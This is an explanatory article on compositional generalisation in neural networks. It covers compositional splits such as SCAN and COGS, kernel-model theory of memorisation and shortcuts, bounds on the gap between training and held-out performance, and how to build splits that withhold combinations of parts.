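# Training performance and held-out performance on compositional datasets: why low training loss does not show compositional generalisation

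## What a compositional dataset tests

A compositional dataset is a collection of examples that combine a small set of reusable units according to fixed rules. The units might be words in a command, colours and shapes in a picture, or functions in a program. Machine learning researchers use these datasets to test whether a model that has learned the units in some combinations can also handle them in new ones, an ability called compositional generalisation. The dataset's builder can leave chosen combinations out of the training data while still including every unit. Models often fit the training examples almost perfectly and then fail on the missing combinations, so low training error does not show compositional generalisation, which has to be tested separately.

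### A grid with three cells missing

The smallest useful case is a grid. Three colours and three shapes give nine kinds of picture, and the experimenter withholds three of them from training:

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | training | training | withheld |
| **green** | withheld | training | training |
| **blue** | training | withheld | training |

"Red" and "triangle" are *parts*, the elementary units of the dataset. "Red triangle" is a *combination*, an arrangement of parts that forms an example or a piece of one. A division of the data like this one, in which every part occurs in training but some combinations occur only in the test, is a *compositional split*. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, speak of "atoms" and "compounds" instead, and give an illustration from question answering. A model trains on "Who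 directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" (They also devised a numerical measure of how far the combinations in two sets differ, which is useful for datasets too large to draw as a grid.)

Suppose each of the six training cells supplies 1,000 pictures that vary in size, position and shade. The experimenter trains the model on 800 from each cell, 4,800 in all, and keeps the other 1,200 as an *in-distribution validation set*. The model has not seen these pictures, but they show the same six combinations in the same proportions. Pictures from the three withheld cells make up the *compositional test set*.

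The model's task is to describe each picture in two words, colour and then shape. For every picture it spreads probability over the possible descriptions, and the *training loss* measures how little of that probability lands on the right ones. The usual choice, cross-entropy, averages the negative logarithm of $p_i$, the probability that the model gives to the correct description of training picture $i$:

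$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

A model that spreads its probability evenly over all nine descriptions has a loss of about 2.2, while one that always puts 99% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce $L$, which includes nothing from the three withheld cells. An *epoch* is one pass through all 4,800 training pictures, and a *checkpoint* is the model's saved state at one moment.

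Researchers usually report *exact match* alongside the loss because it is easier to interpret. It is 1 if the whole output is correct and 0 otherwise, so "red square" for a red triangle scores 0 even though the colour is right. Longer outputs are harder to get entirely right. If a model gets each of 25 output symbols right with probability 0.99, independently, it produces the whole sequence correctly only about 78% of the time. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trains small Transformers (the network design behind current language models) on cross-entropy loss for at most 3,000 epochs, and stops a run once exact match on a set of held-out commands has not improved for 200 epochs.

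The *compositional gap* is a model's performance on training or in-distribution data minus its performance on the compositional test set, using a stated measure. A model with 98% exact match on the validation pictures and 20% on the withheld cells has a gap of 78 percentage points.

Abramov (2026), in *Complexity Induction*, ran nearly this experiment, with three shapes, four colours and two of the twelve combinations withheld. An ordinary image classifier scored above 99% on new pictures of the ten familiar combinations. It scored 0% on the withheld ones, in every run and for two different choices of withheld combinations. This is partly because the classifier picks one of twelve undivided labels, and a withheld label such as "red-circle" was never the right answer in training, so reducing the loss meant keeping that label's probability low. Abramov then froze the trained network and retrained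 only its last layer, on labels that gave partial credit to classes with a colour or shape name in common. Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose to an average of 77% for one choice and 41% for the other. So the network had already partly separated colour from shape, although the new labels also provided information about which class names share a word.

A gap between training and held-out performance shows only that one model, trained in one way, gives wrong outputs for certain combinations. The model may still have usable information about the parts, and a different dataset, output format or training recipe might produce a different result.

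The same design also works for models that generate pictures from descriptions. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators on selected combinations of properties, including eight colours and four shapes, and measures whether a generated picture has the properties requested.

### Memorising examples and memorising combinations

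When people say that a model has memorised its training data, they usually mean that it has stored individual examples with their answers. On the grid, such a model would recognise each of the 4,800 training pictures but fail on a new picture of a red circle. Testing on the in-distribution validation set is enough to detect this.

A model can also memorise whole combinations. It might learn what a red circle looks like at any size and position, and do the same for each of the other five cells, without learning colour separately from shape. This model describes new red circles correctly, and its validation score is as high as its training score, so only testing on the withheld cells reveals the problem.

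In an ordinary random split, the experimenter shuffles all the pictures and sets some aside for testing, so pictures from every cell appear in both the training and test sets. This split can show whether a model has memorised individual examples, but not whether it has memorised combinations, because the test set contains no new combinations.

The review *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses a toy language that the philosopher Gareth Evans used to make a similar point. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might know a hundred separate facts, one per sentence. The two speakers would agree on all hundred sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker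 understands it in sentences with the other predicates. A compositional split tests a neural network in roughly the same way.

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out that studies of memorisation tend to look for copies of entire training examples, because fragments are hard to identify and match in natural images and text. The paper avoids this problem by using synthetic data whose fragments are known, and finds a regime of partial memorisation between generalising and copying whole examples.

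*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) gives a way to measure how much language models memorise combinations. It scores strings from a known grammar in bits, where 0 corresponds to no knowledge of the grammar and −14.51 to complete knowledge. A trained model that scores below −14.51 on familiar strings must have learned which particular combinations occurred in training, because learning the grammar alone cannot lower the score that far. When the rules leave the next word partly uncertain, as they do here, training loss can therefore be lower than perfect knowledge of the rules would allow.

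### SCAN and the verb "jump"

Interest in recombination predates these datasets. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human language ability is systematic, meaning that native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book, by contrast, might well know one sentence and not the other. They concluded that thought must use representations with parts, and that the neural networks of the time were therefore the wrong model of the mind.

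Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this on recurrent networks, which read and write sequences one symbol at a time and were then the main method for machine translation. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP four times. Thirteen input words, six actions and a small grammar yield 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network configurations and ran each five times from different random starting weights.

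They first split the commands at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The best configuration translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. This took some recombination, since the full test commands were new, but most of their halves had appeared in training. For example, the training set held dozens of other commands with each half of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". Even in a variant that trained on 2% of all commands, every test phrase without an "and" or "after" had also occurred in training, eight times on average. A network that stored such phrases whole and learned to join two of them would do very well on these tests.

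For the compositional split, the training set contained "run", "walk" and "look" in all their combinations, but "jump" only as a one-word command. To make sure the networks learned that command, Lake and Baroni repeated it until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations. The test set contained every longer command with "jump" in it. The best configuration for this split got 1.2% of them right. The configuration that did best across all the experiments got 0.08%, even though its training accuracy was above 99.5%. In a typical run, it translated only two of the longer commands correctly, and both began with "jump and".

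The same procedure with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. The difference arises because the training set also contained the action LTURN in the translations of "walk left", "run around left" and many other commands, so the networks had plenty of evidence of how it behaves in context, while JUMP occurred only in the translation of "jump". Two splits that withhold combinations in the same formal way can therefore be very unequal tests. The high accuracy also did not seem to reflect a grasp of the rule. One "turn left" network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

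The "jump" test could be considered unfair, since nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is the same sort of word as "run". Lake and Baroni granted that the networks may have had too little evidence, and added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands reached 38.3% with eight added commands and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn how to combine "jump" with other words, but they needed far more demonstrations than a person would.

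*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) replied to Lake and Baroni within a year. Lake and Baroni had trained for a fixed number of steps with no validation set. Bastings and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training examples for validation and used them to decide when to stop training. Their best network scored 12.5% on "jump", which is higher than Lake and Baroni's result but still a failure. They also doubted that a good SCAN score requires composition. A network without access to its own previous outputs still scored 100% on the random split and about 91% on "turn left". On the reverse task, from actions back to commands, its scores on these splits fell to 51% and 17%. They concluded that much of SCAN can be solved by translating phrase by phrase.

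### COGS and the hedgehog

SCAN covers only a very small part of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is closer to natural language. Its task is to turn an English sentence into a logical form, a notation for who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), meaning that there is a cat and it is the agent of a smiling event. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the compositional test set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of generalisation. For instance, the noun "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but is the object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog").

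COGS also includes 3,000 test sentences from the training distribution, so the gap between ordinary sentences and new combinations can be measured on a single trained model. On SCAN, the 99.8% and 1.2% came from separate networks trained on different splits. The models tested on COGS scored 96 to 99% by exact match on the ordinary sentences. On the new combinations, a Transformer averaged 35%, and two kinds of recurrent network averaged 32% and 16%. Across runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, scores on the new combinations had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, while scores on the ordinary sentences hardly varied.

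The 35% is an average over cases with very different scores. Almost all the successes were in *lexical* generalisation, where a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but one it had not appeared in before. For example, all the Transformer runs scored close to 100% on passive sentences whose verbs had occurred only in the active voice during training. On *structural* generalisation, where the arrangement of phrases is new, every model scored at or near zero. Training contained modified nouns only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and no model could reliably interpret "The cake on the table burned", which has a modified noun as the subject.

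Later training recipes raised both sets of scores. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a Transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81%. Specialised methods have since come close to perfect accuracy on both datasets, though *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many of them need either additional generated training data or drastic changes to the architecture. The datasets are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, reports exact match on both. There is still no agreement on what the early failures meant. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo consider it an open question whether Transformers can generalise compositionally, and think it premature to blame the architecture for the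 near-zero structural scores. They point instead to the training data. COGS has many nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase, so training on it does little to make a network treat one kind of noun phrase as interchangeable with another.

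## Why fitting the training data leaves unseen combinations open

Particular networks failed on SCAN and COGS, and later training recipes fixed many of those failures. But even for a network with no known failures, a good training score does not show whether it can handle unseen combinations. The training loss is computed only on the training examples, so a model that handles the withheld combinations can have the same loss as one that does not. The outcome depends on which of the models that fit the data the training procedure favours.

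### A lookup table with zero loss

On the three-by-three grid of colours and shapes, a lookup table can fit the training data as well as the intended rule does. The table, which is the extreme case of memorising whole combinations, lists a description for each of the six kinds of training picture and outputs "red circle" for anything else. Both models give probability 1 to the correct description of every training picture, so every term of the loss is $-\log 1 = 0$ and both have a training loss of exactly zero. However, the rule describes every picture from the withheld cells correctly, while the table gets them all wrong.

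Many models fall between these two. If a model treats all the pictures in a cell alike, it can give any of nine descriptions to each of the three withheld cells, so there are $9^3 = 729$ ways to complete the grid. One is correct on all three cells, and 512 are wrong on all three. All 729 give zero training loss and a perfect score on the in-distribution validation set, so lowering the training loss from 0.01 to 0.001 doesn't rule out any of them.

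### How far apart the two scores can be

The lookup table is an extreme case, and it would be useful to know how the possible gap depends on the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, prove a bound on it. Their setting is a robot that receives an instruction $l = (l_1, \dots, l_n)$ with several parts, such as which object to pick up, which container to put it in and which button to press. The context $z$ is what the cameras show together with the robot's own position, and $a$ is the action. Training cases follow a distribution $p(z,a,l)$ and test cases a distribution $q(z,a,l)$. If $L_\theta(z,a,l)$ is the loss on a single case for a model with weights $\theta$, the expected losses, or risks, are

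$$R_p(\theta) = \int p(z,a,l)\,L_\theta(z,a,l)\,dz\,da\,dl, \qquad R_q(\theta) = \int q(z,a,l)\,L_\theta(z,a,l)\,dz\,da\,dl,$$

and the gap is $\Delta = R_q - R_p$. Note that $R_p$ is an average over the whole training distribution. On the grid, the in-distribution validation set estimates it.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and some ceiling $M$. Pick any one part of the instruction and call it $u$, and let $v$ stand for all the other parts together, so that $l = (u,v)$. Proposition 4.1 states that the gap is at most $M$ times the sum of three terms:

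$$\begin{aligned} |\Delta| &\le M\,(T_{\text{part}} + T_{\text{comb}} + T_{\text{context}}), \quad\text{where}\\ T_{\text{part}} &= \sum_u |q(u)-p(u)|,\\ T_{\text{comb}} &= \sum_u p(u)\sum_v |q(v\mid u)-p(v\mid u)|,\\ T_{\text{context}} &= \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\int |q(z,a\mid u,v)-p(z,a\mid u,v)|\,dz\,da. \end{aligned}$$

Each term adds up the absolute differences between two distributions, which gives 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. The first term measures shift in single parts, for example when a third of the training pictures are red but half of the test pictures are. The second term measures shift in how parts combine. Red may be equally common in both sets, but occur with circles and squares in training and with triangles in the test. The last term measures shift in contexts and actions for the same combination, for example when the red circles in the test are larger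 than those in training.

The proof changes one factor at a time. The test distribution is a product $q_1q_2q_3$, where $q_1$ is the probability of the part $u$, $q_2$ that of the other parts given $u$, and $q_3$ that of the context and action given the whole instruction. The training distribution is likewise $p_1p_2p_3$. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned} q_1q_2q_3 - p_1p_2p_3 ={}& (q_1-p_1)\,q_2\,q_3\\ &+ p_1\,(q_2-p_2)\,q_3\\ &+ p_1\,p_2\,(q_3-p_3), \end{aligned}$$

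because the intermediate products cancel when one multiplies out the brackets. Multiplying both sides by the loss and integrating turns the left side into $\Delta$. On the right, the loss is never more than $M$ and the remaining factors are probabilities, so each line contributes at most $M$ times the matching term of the bound.

Suppose a model is tested uniformly on all 16 cells of a four-by-four grid but trained only on the four diagonal cells, in equal proportions. Each training cell has the same kind of picture as in the test, and every row and column is equally common in both, so the single-part and context terms are zero. The combination term compares the column probabilities within a row. In training, one column has probability 1, whereas in the test each of the four has probability ¼, so the absolute differences add up to $\tfrac34 + 3\cdot\tfrac14 = 1.5$. If training covers eight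 cells instead, two in each row and column, two columns have probability ½ each, and the sum is $4\cdot\tfrac14 = 1.0$.

The bounds are therefore $1.5M$ and $1.0M$. Neither is informative, because two numbers between 0 and $M$ can never differ by more than $M$. Subtracting the constant $M/2$ from the loss fixes this. The subtraction leaves $\Delta$ unchanged because $p$ and $q$ both sum to 1, and the shifted loss is at most $M/2$ in absolute value. The same proof then works with $M/2$ in place of $M$, which halves every bound.

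| Training cells, out of 16 | Combination term | Bound as stated | Halved bound | Gap of a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (diagonal) | 1.5 | 1.5*M* | 0.75*M* | 0.75*M* |
| 8 (two per row and column) | 1.0 | 1.0*M* | 0.5*M* | 0.5*M* |

An upper bound limits the size of the gap but doesn't show that a gap occurs. The intended rule has no gap on either training set, yet its bound is the same as any other model's, since none of the three terms contains $\theta$. The lookup table proves that a gap can occur. It has zero loss on the cells in its training set and, at worst, a loss of $M$ on each of the others, which make up 12 of the 16 cells for one training set and 8 for the other. In that worst case the gap equals the halved bound, so no tighter bound is possible from these quantities alone.

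The improvement from 0.75 to 0.5 comes entirely from the test, which now contains more cells seen in training. If the experimenter tests only on withheld cells, as in most compositional splits, the training and test columns in each row do not overlap, so the combination term is 2 for both training sets and the halved bound is $M$ either way. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect better performance on a given withheld cell after training on eight cells rather than four, although the accompanying robot experiments do find such an improvement.

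The bound also assumes that the loss cannot exceed $M$. This rules out cross-entropy, which can be arbitrarily large when the model is confident in a wrong answer. The bound does apply to exact-match error, where $M = 1$ and a gap of $0.75M$ means 75 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a bounded training loss does not imply good compositional generalisation. They also show that the combination term drops out of the bound if a policy handles one stage at a time and its loss at each stage depends only on the context, the action and the instruction part for that stage. Only shifts in single parts, and in contexts and actions given that part, then remain. This is a strong assumption about the model, and the remaining terms can still be large, because where the robot put the last object affects what its cameras show now, even if the policy ignores that earlier instruction. Some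 tasks also require the policy to consider the parts together. For example, if two objects must go into different containers, the right place for the first depends on the instruction for the second.

### What training tends to choose

Training consistently favours some of the 729 completions over others. Large networks usually have many solutions that fit the training data, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the training procedure consistently steers the network towards a particular one. Researchers can write down which solution that is for kernel models, but not for most networks.

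A kernel model maps each input $x$ to fixed features $\phi(x)$ and predicts $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$. Training adjusts only the weights $w$. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, leads to the *minimum-norm* fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the solutions that match the training data. The predictions then depend on the features only through the kernel $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which measures how similar two inputs are.

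A two-by-two addition table is enough to see what this preference does. Training contains $0+0=0$, $0+1=1$ and $1+0=1$. The withheld cell is $1+1$, and the right answer is 2. The model has one feature for each part (0 on the left, 1 on the left, 0 on the right, 1 on the right), equal to 1 when that part is present. It also has one feature for each whole combination, equal to $\sqrt{s}$ when that exact combination is present. Two cells then have a similarity of 1 for each part they share, plus $s$ if they are the same cell. With $d = 2+s$, and the training cells in the order given above, the kernel matrix and the targets are

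$$K = \begin{pmatrix} d & 1 & 1\\ 1 & d & 0\\ 1 & 0 & d\end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The minimum-norm prediction for any cell is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training cells, with coefficients that solve $Ka = y$. By symmetry $a_2 = a_3$, which leaves two equations:

$$d\,a_1 + 2a_2 = 0, \qquad a_1 + d\,a_2 = 1.$$

The solution is $a_2 = d/(d^2-2)$ and $a_1 = -2/(d^2-2)$. The determinant of $K$ is $d(d^2-2)$, which is positive for every $s \ge 0$, so the model always fits the three training cells exactly. The withheld cell shares nothing with $0+0$ and one part with each of the other two cells. Its prediction is therefore

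$$f(1,1) = a_2 + a_3 = \frac{2d}{d^2-2}.$$

| *s* | Training error | On 0+1: from the parts | On 0+1: from the whole combination | Prediction for 1+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The middle columns show where the missing amount goes. At $s=1$ the model reaches the correct answer for $0+1$ by taking 0.57 from the parts and 0.43 from a feature that is active only for this cell. The exact addition rule gives each 1 a value of 1 and sets everything else to 0, including the whole-combination features, and it fits the training cells just as well. But its squared weights sum to 2, against 0.86 for the mixture, because spreading an answer over several features makes the sum of squares smaller. When rounded to a whole number, the prediction for the unseen combination $1+1$ is wrong once $s$ exceeds about 0.23.

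$K$ is the kernel of a model with only part features, plus $s$ times the identity matrix. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of $s$ on the squared weights, adds the same term to the parts-only kernel. On the withheld cell, this model therefore gives the same answer as a parts-only ridge model, which underfits its training data. On the training cells, the combination features fit the error that the part features leave, so the training error is zero.

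The three training cells are consistent with addition, which gives 2 on the fourth cell, but also with logical "or", which gives 1, and "exclusive or", which gives 0. The fit with $s=1$ is closer to "or" than to addition. As with "jump" in SCAN, the dataset's builder knows the intended rule, but the training data alone do not determine it.

### Parts that add up, and two ways to go wrong

The kernel theory behind this example comes from Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so that red is no more like orange than it is like blue. They regard this as the best case for compositional generalisation. For inputs with two parts, they prove that every kernel model of this kind has the form

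$$f(z_1,z_2) = \begin{cases} f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2) & \text{for combinations seen in training,}\\ f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2) & \text{for withheld combinations.}\end{cases}$$

When inputs have more parts, the model adds up one value for each part, pair or larger group that the input shares with some training example. This is called *conjunction-wise additivity*. It follows from the weighted sum of similarities, because each similarity can be split into contributions from the parts and groups of parts that the two inputs share. A group that no training example contains therefore contributes nothing.

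So the term $f_{12}$ can fit any training set, but it is absent for the withheld pairs used in the compositional test. These models therefore cannot solve a two-part task on withheld pairs unless its answers are sums of part values. Suppose A and C belong to one class and D and F to another, and the model should output a positive number for a withheld pair from the same class and a negative number otherwise. Then $f_1(A)+f_2(C)$ and $f_1(D)+f_2(F)$ must both be positive, while $f_1(A)+f_2(F)$ and $f_1(D)+f_2(C)$ must both be negative. The model can learn every training pair, but it cannot meet these conditions, because the two positive sums and the two negative sums contain the same four values and so have the same total.

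Even when the task is additive, the model may find the wrong values. The shrinkage in the addition table is an instance of what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a *memorisation leak*, in which the model uses the whole-combination features for part of the answer although it could do without them. They calculate its size for larger addition tables. Let both parts take the values −4 to 4, and let the training set contain every pair in which at least one part belongs to a chosen set of $p$ values that average zero. Then the prediction on every withheld pair is the right sum multiplied by

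$$m = \frac{p\,S}{1+(p-2)\,S},$$

where $S$ is the share of the representation that encodes each single part. In the notation of the small table, $S = 1/(2+s)$. With $s = 0.5$ and only pairs that contain a 0 in training, $m$ is ⅔, so the model answers 4.67 for $4+3$. With three such values in place of one, $m$ rises to 0.86 and the answer to 6. The factor reaches 1 only when $S = ½$, which means no combination features at all. Depth makes things worse: in a network with random weights and a standard activation function (ReLU), the combination features take over completely as the number of layers grows, and the model turns into a lookup table.

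The other failure is a *shortcut bias*. Each input consists of a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature decides whether the answer is category 1 or 2, and in context 2 the second feature decides. Each feature has six values, three for each category, giving 36 feature pairs. The hardest split withholds all nine pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Of the remaining 27 pairs, 18 have the answer "category 1" in context 1, and 18 have the answer "category 2" in context 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training data right from the context alone and memorise the rest, but this strategy gets every withheld pair wrong. A conjunction-wise additive model can represent the correct rule, but which solution it finds depends on how strongly its features encode pairs of input parts. Each kernel model scored either 100%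 or 0% on the withheld cases. When the split withheld fewer pairs, the context predicted the answer much less reliably, and a far wider range of models succeeded.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested whether this carries over to ordinary deep networks by training convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers on pairs of small photographs, adjusting all the weights. In the addition task, each image class stood for a number and the network had to output the sum. The networks' average predictions on withheld pairs lay close to a straight line against the true sums, with a slope below 1, as expected from the memorisation leak. The slope rose when the training set included more values, and also when the two images were further apart. In the convolutional networks, moving the images apart made the internal representation less specific to whole pairs.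 In the context task, all three kinds of network scored above chance on the easier splits and below chance on the hardest one. Scoring below chance is stronger evidence for a shortcut than a merely poor score, because a network that had learned nothing useful would be right about half the time. But the residual networks and Vision Transformers did not fit the addition training data perfectly, so some of the compression in their predictions may have a different cause.

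### Data that contain exceptions

So far memorising has looked like a fault. But real data have irregular verbs and other exceptions, and a model that refused to store them would be wrong about its own training examples. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, study a ranking task with one exception. The model learns from neighbouring pairs that A beats B, B beats C and so on down to G, but also that E beats C, which contradicts the order. It should store the exception and still infer that B beats F. In their solution for kernel models, $r_j$ is the rank that the model gives to item $j$, and the output is

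$$f(j,k) = \begin{cases} r_j - r_k & \text{for unseen pairs,}\\ m\,y_{jk} + (1-m)(r_j - r_k) & \text{for training pairs,}\end{cases}$$

where $y_{jk}$ is the training label and $m$ lies between 0 and 1. This $m$ differs from the shrinkage factor above. It reaches 1, meaning perfect recall, when there are whole-combination features and no penalty on the weights.

The formula separates the part of training performance that can transfer from the part that cannot. A model without combination features has $m=0$ and gets the exception wrong. A model with only combination features is a lookup table. A model with both kinds of features can store the exception and rank the other items correctly, but whether it does depends on its features and the penalty, because the exception also disturbs the ranks. When Cheng and Lippl finetuned pretrained language models on ordered relations, the models mostly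 generalised correctly but also made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) makes exceptions a fixed fraction of the data. Each input $x$ is a random vector of large dimension $D$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ its label follows a hidden rule, $y = \mathrm{sign}(w_\star\cdot x/\sqrt{D})$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a "fact" that the model can only memorise. The training data do not mark which labels are facts. The measures of success are recall of the facts and accuracy of the rule on new inputs.

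A linear model cannot do well on both. Kernel models can, and in this setting only two numbers about the kernel matter, so that one can write it as

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the normalised overlap of two inputs. Two different random vectors in many dimensions have an overlap close to 0, which makes $\rho^2$ negligible, while a vector's overlap with itself is 1. The $\mu_\star$ term thus has the same job as the whole-combination features in the addition table: it picks out individual training inputs and adds almost nothing on new ones.

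Any kernel with $\mu_\star > 0$ can fit all the training labels, including the random ones, but the resulting models differ in how well they learn the rule. With squared loss and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best ratio $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ is about 0.94. At that ratio, a model with perfect recall also has the lowest rule error that any of these kernels can reach with any penalty. With about 2.2 training examples per dimension, that error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method of recovering the rule from the same data. A larger share of memorising features raises the rule error while the training error stays at zero. With a smaller share, the model needs a penalty to reach its lowest rule error, and it then fails to recall some facts.

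Some memorising capacity is harmless or even useful in this model, whereas any amount of it hurt in the addition table. This is partly because the rule's answer here is only a sign, which does not change when an output shrinks towards zero. The tests also differ, because Farné and colleagues draw their new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs and withhold no combinations. Their result shows that a network can memorise individual examples and still learn a rule, so memorisation alone is not evidence of failure, but this result does not carry over to a compositional split.

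### Networks that learn their own features

The kernel theory assumes that features stay fixed. Very wide networks come close to this under certain conditions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that their weights barely move from their starting values and training amounts to kernel regression, which researchers call the "lazy" regime. Practical networks often operate far from that limit. In the "rich" regime, the internal representation changes during training and adapts to the task. A network may also move from one regime to the other. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites earlier work that uses such a transition to explain delayed generalisation, in which held-out accuracy rises long after the network has fitted the training data.

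In Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments, the share of the representation that encoded single parts changed substantially while the convolutional networks trained, so these networks were not kernel models. The slopes also did not follow the formula for $m$ in detail. When the training pairs all contained −4 or 4, the ends of the range, fully connected networks added the withheld pairs perfectly, although the formula predicts shrinkage. When the training pairs all contained −2 or 2 instead, the networks added perfectly inside that range but not beyond it.

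The clearest exception is the task with two classes of items, which no kernel model of this kind can solve. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on it from large and from small starting weights. Those with large starting weights stayed in the lazy regime, learned the training pairs and failed on the withheld ones, as the theory predicts. Those with small starting weights learned new features and generalised to the withheld pairs. Each unit in these networks ended up with the same weights for all the items of a class, so what it learned from A with B and B with C also applied to A with C. They suggest that training from small weights favours solutions with few distinct features, and that using one feature for a whole class requires fewer features than using a separate one for each pair.

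The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes work by Saxe and Sodhani in which the solution that a network can learn fastest tends to dominate. Every example that a shared rule covers reinforces it, while a memorised answer is reinforced only when its own example comes up, so the shared rule often dominates. Whether it does depends on the data and the network. In the context task, networks that learned their features still used the shortcut on the hardest split. In the two-class task, convolutional networks did not generalise to withheld pairs of digits at all when the digits were drawn on top of each other, and began to do so only as the digits were moved apart.

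## Building a split that withholds combinations and keeps the parts

A network can succeed on some withheld pairs and fail on others, depending partly on which pairs the training set contains. The experimenter who chooses what to withhold therefore influences the score. Building a compositional split takes five steps:

1. List the parts.
2. Decide what counts as a combination.
3. Choose some combinations, and move every example that contains one of them to the test set.
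4. Confirm that every part in the test set also occurs in training.
5. Confirm that the training data determine the right answers for the withheld combinations.

The first four steps are trivial for the three-by-three grid of colours and shapes, but the first two require decisions for a dataset of sentences. Keysers and colleagues designed Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) so that software could track both parts and combinations. The dataset has 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each paired with a database query that finds the answer. A generator produces the questions and queries from 443 rules and records which rules it applied and how they depend on each other. The parts are the rules, and the combinations are connected pieces of these records. Keysers and colleagues kept the rules few and made each one behave the same way in every context, without any conditions.

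The fourth step is easy to check but easy to forget for outputs. COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical forms, has three kinds of structural test. Moisio and colleagues point out that two of them require variable names that never occur in training. A network that writes its output symbol by symbol has practically no chance on these, so its near-zero scores are poor evidence about its ability to compose. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, discard any split whose test set contains an output symbol that is missing from training.

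### Whether the training data determine the answer

A training set can contain every part and still not determine the right answers for the withheld combinations. Suppose it has only red circles, green squares and blue triangles. All three colours and all three shapes are present, but each colour always occurs with the same shape, so the data don't show whether the first word of a description names the colour or the shape. If it names the colour, the right description of a red triangle is "red triangle". If it names the shape, "blue" means triangle and "circle" means red, so the right description is "blue circle". The six-cell training set rules out the second reading because it contains both red circles and red squares, and their descriptions both begin with "red".

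In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) turn this requirement into a formal check. Their datasets are small artificial worlds with a set of states and a few actions. A transition $(s,a,s')$ records that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Each world obeys a constraint, for example that "left" and "right" undo each other. The constraint and the training transitions *entail* a withheld transition if every world that satisfies the constraint and agrees with the training transitions also contains the withheld one. Under this constraint, training on $(2,\text{left},1)$ entails $(1,\text{right},2)$. Withholding one transition can remove the evidence for another, so Detkov and Thomson build the test set greedily and check entailment as they go.

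Whether the training examples determine a withheld answer depends on the constraint one assumes. The addition table from the previous section determines $1+1$ only if one assumes that each number contributes a fixed amount and the contributions add up. Under that assumption, adding the answers for $0+1$ and $1+0$ and subtracting the answer for $0+0$ gives 2. The model has to learn the constraint from the data, which may contain little evidence for it. In one experiment, transformers recovered 2% of the withheld transitions when 31 training transitions demonstrated the constraint, and 93% when 922 did.

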